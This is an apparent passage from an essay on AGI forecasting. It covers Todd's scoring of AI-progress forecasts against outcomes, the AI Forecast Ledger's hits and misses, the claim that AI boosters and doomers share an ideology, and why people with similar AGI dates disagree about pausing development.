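Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that both sides of the dispute between AI "boosters" and "doomers" grew out of the same bundle of ideologies. In another article, which DAIR quotes, Torres says of effective accelerationists and effective altruists that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". The history of the forecasts gives this some support. Legg took his early date from Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, and the founders of e/acc made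 a "technocapital singularity" their goal. Many people in both camps also expect intelligence to spread beyond the Earth.

One reply is that the label covers too many people. Globaia, which explains the paper's terms for a general audience, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of their views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. It reads the paper's claim as about the ideologies driving the race, not about each person in it. That reading makes the claim more plausible but less useful for explaining why a particular forecaster chose a particular year.

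A defender of either camp could also reply that where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true. If AI might kill everyone, the danger is the same whoever first thought of it. Two groups can also want a similar distant future but disagree about whether people alive today will survive to see it, which is an important difference.

Forecast dates can test only a small part of Gebru and Torres's argument. If a common ideology produced a common forecast, people within one camp should have agreed from the start. In 2021, the medians of four safety forecasters, Kokotajlo, Cotra, Karnofsky and Lifland, ranged from 2029 to 2060. Verdon gave no date, and Sacks thought other people's dates were too early. Ideology therefore seems a poor predictor of dates. But Gebru and Torres wrote mainly about why people want AGI and whom it would harm, which dates cannot confirm or refute.

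### Todd's scoring of the forecasts

AGI dates are hard to assess until AGI arrives, but forecasters have also predicted test scores and revenue. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
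| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

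Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, although events have moved somewhat more slowly than in its scenario. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, he thinks a guess of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

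Todd was more bullish than most forecasters but still underestimated progress on both tests in the table. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, though it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20% if scores grow by a constant factor. He fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved. His prediction of $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

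AI Forecast Ledger's results are much less flattering. By early September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and counted only one as a hit, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and an older forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. These results are compatible with Todd's, because the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions and three of its four misses came from lab leaders, the one group Todd also found too optimistic. Amodei's forecast even fits Todd's rule, since he allowed three to six months and Anthropic seems to have reached 90% in about ten.

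Todd derived the rule from short-term predictions, and nobody knows whether it holds for longer ones or for milestones as vague as AGI. If it did hold for AGI, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, which would put AGI between late 2028 and late 2035.

His results also don't show that early AGI dates are right. Forecasters may have underestimated test scores because AI was improving fastest at what tests measure, as Erdil had argued. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he says they were right. Still, superforecasters and academic experts, who give the latest AGI dates of any group, have predicted the slowest or nearly the slowest progress on almost every question that can be checked. This is a fair reason to give their late dates less weight than their credentials suggest.

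### Similar dates, opposite policies

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues said it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI. They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei, whose dates are close to theirs, wants a slower pace but opposes a complete pause. Altman also expects AGI very soon, and Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he thinks safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Andreessen thinks AGI is already here and opposes most restrictions. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), he and his business partner Ben Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups.

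The camps disagree mainly about risk. Suppose two people expect AGI in 2028. One thinks it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that an extra year of safety work would cut this to 15%. The other puts the chance at 0.1%. For the first person, a year's delay removes five percentage points of risk. For the second, it can remove at most a tenth of a point, and it postpones better medicine and faster economic growth by a year. Moving the date to 2035 would not by itself change either person's mind about the delay, though the first would have longer to prepare.

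Someone who fears AGI may still oppose a pause if they doubt it would help. A pause helps only if researchers use the time well and rivals also stop, or at least don't get further ahead. Nor does expecting AGI late, or declining to give a date, determine whether someone supports a pause. Erdil, whose date is one of the latest in this history, wants automation sooner. Yudkowsky won't name a year, but he wants governments to stop the work.

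Even people who share a worry about foreign rivals can draw opposite conclusions from it. Andreessen and Horowitz consider American technological supremacy a top political issue and want the government to stay out of the way of the start-ups they think sustain it. Lifland and his co-authors argue that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. They think that without better security, an American company that got there first could end up building the system for China too.
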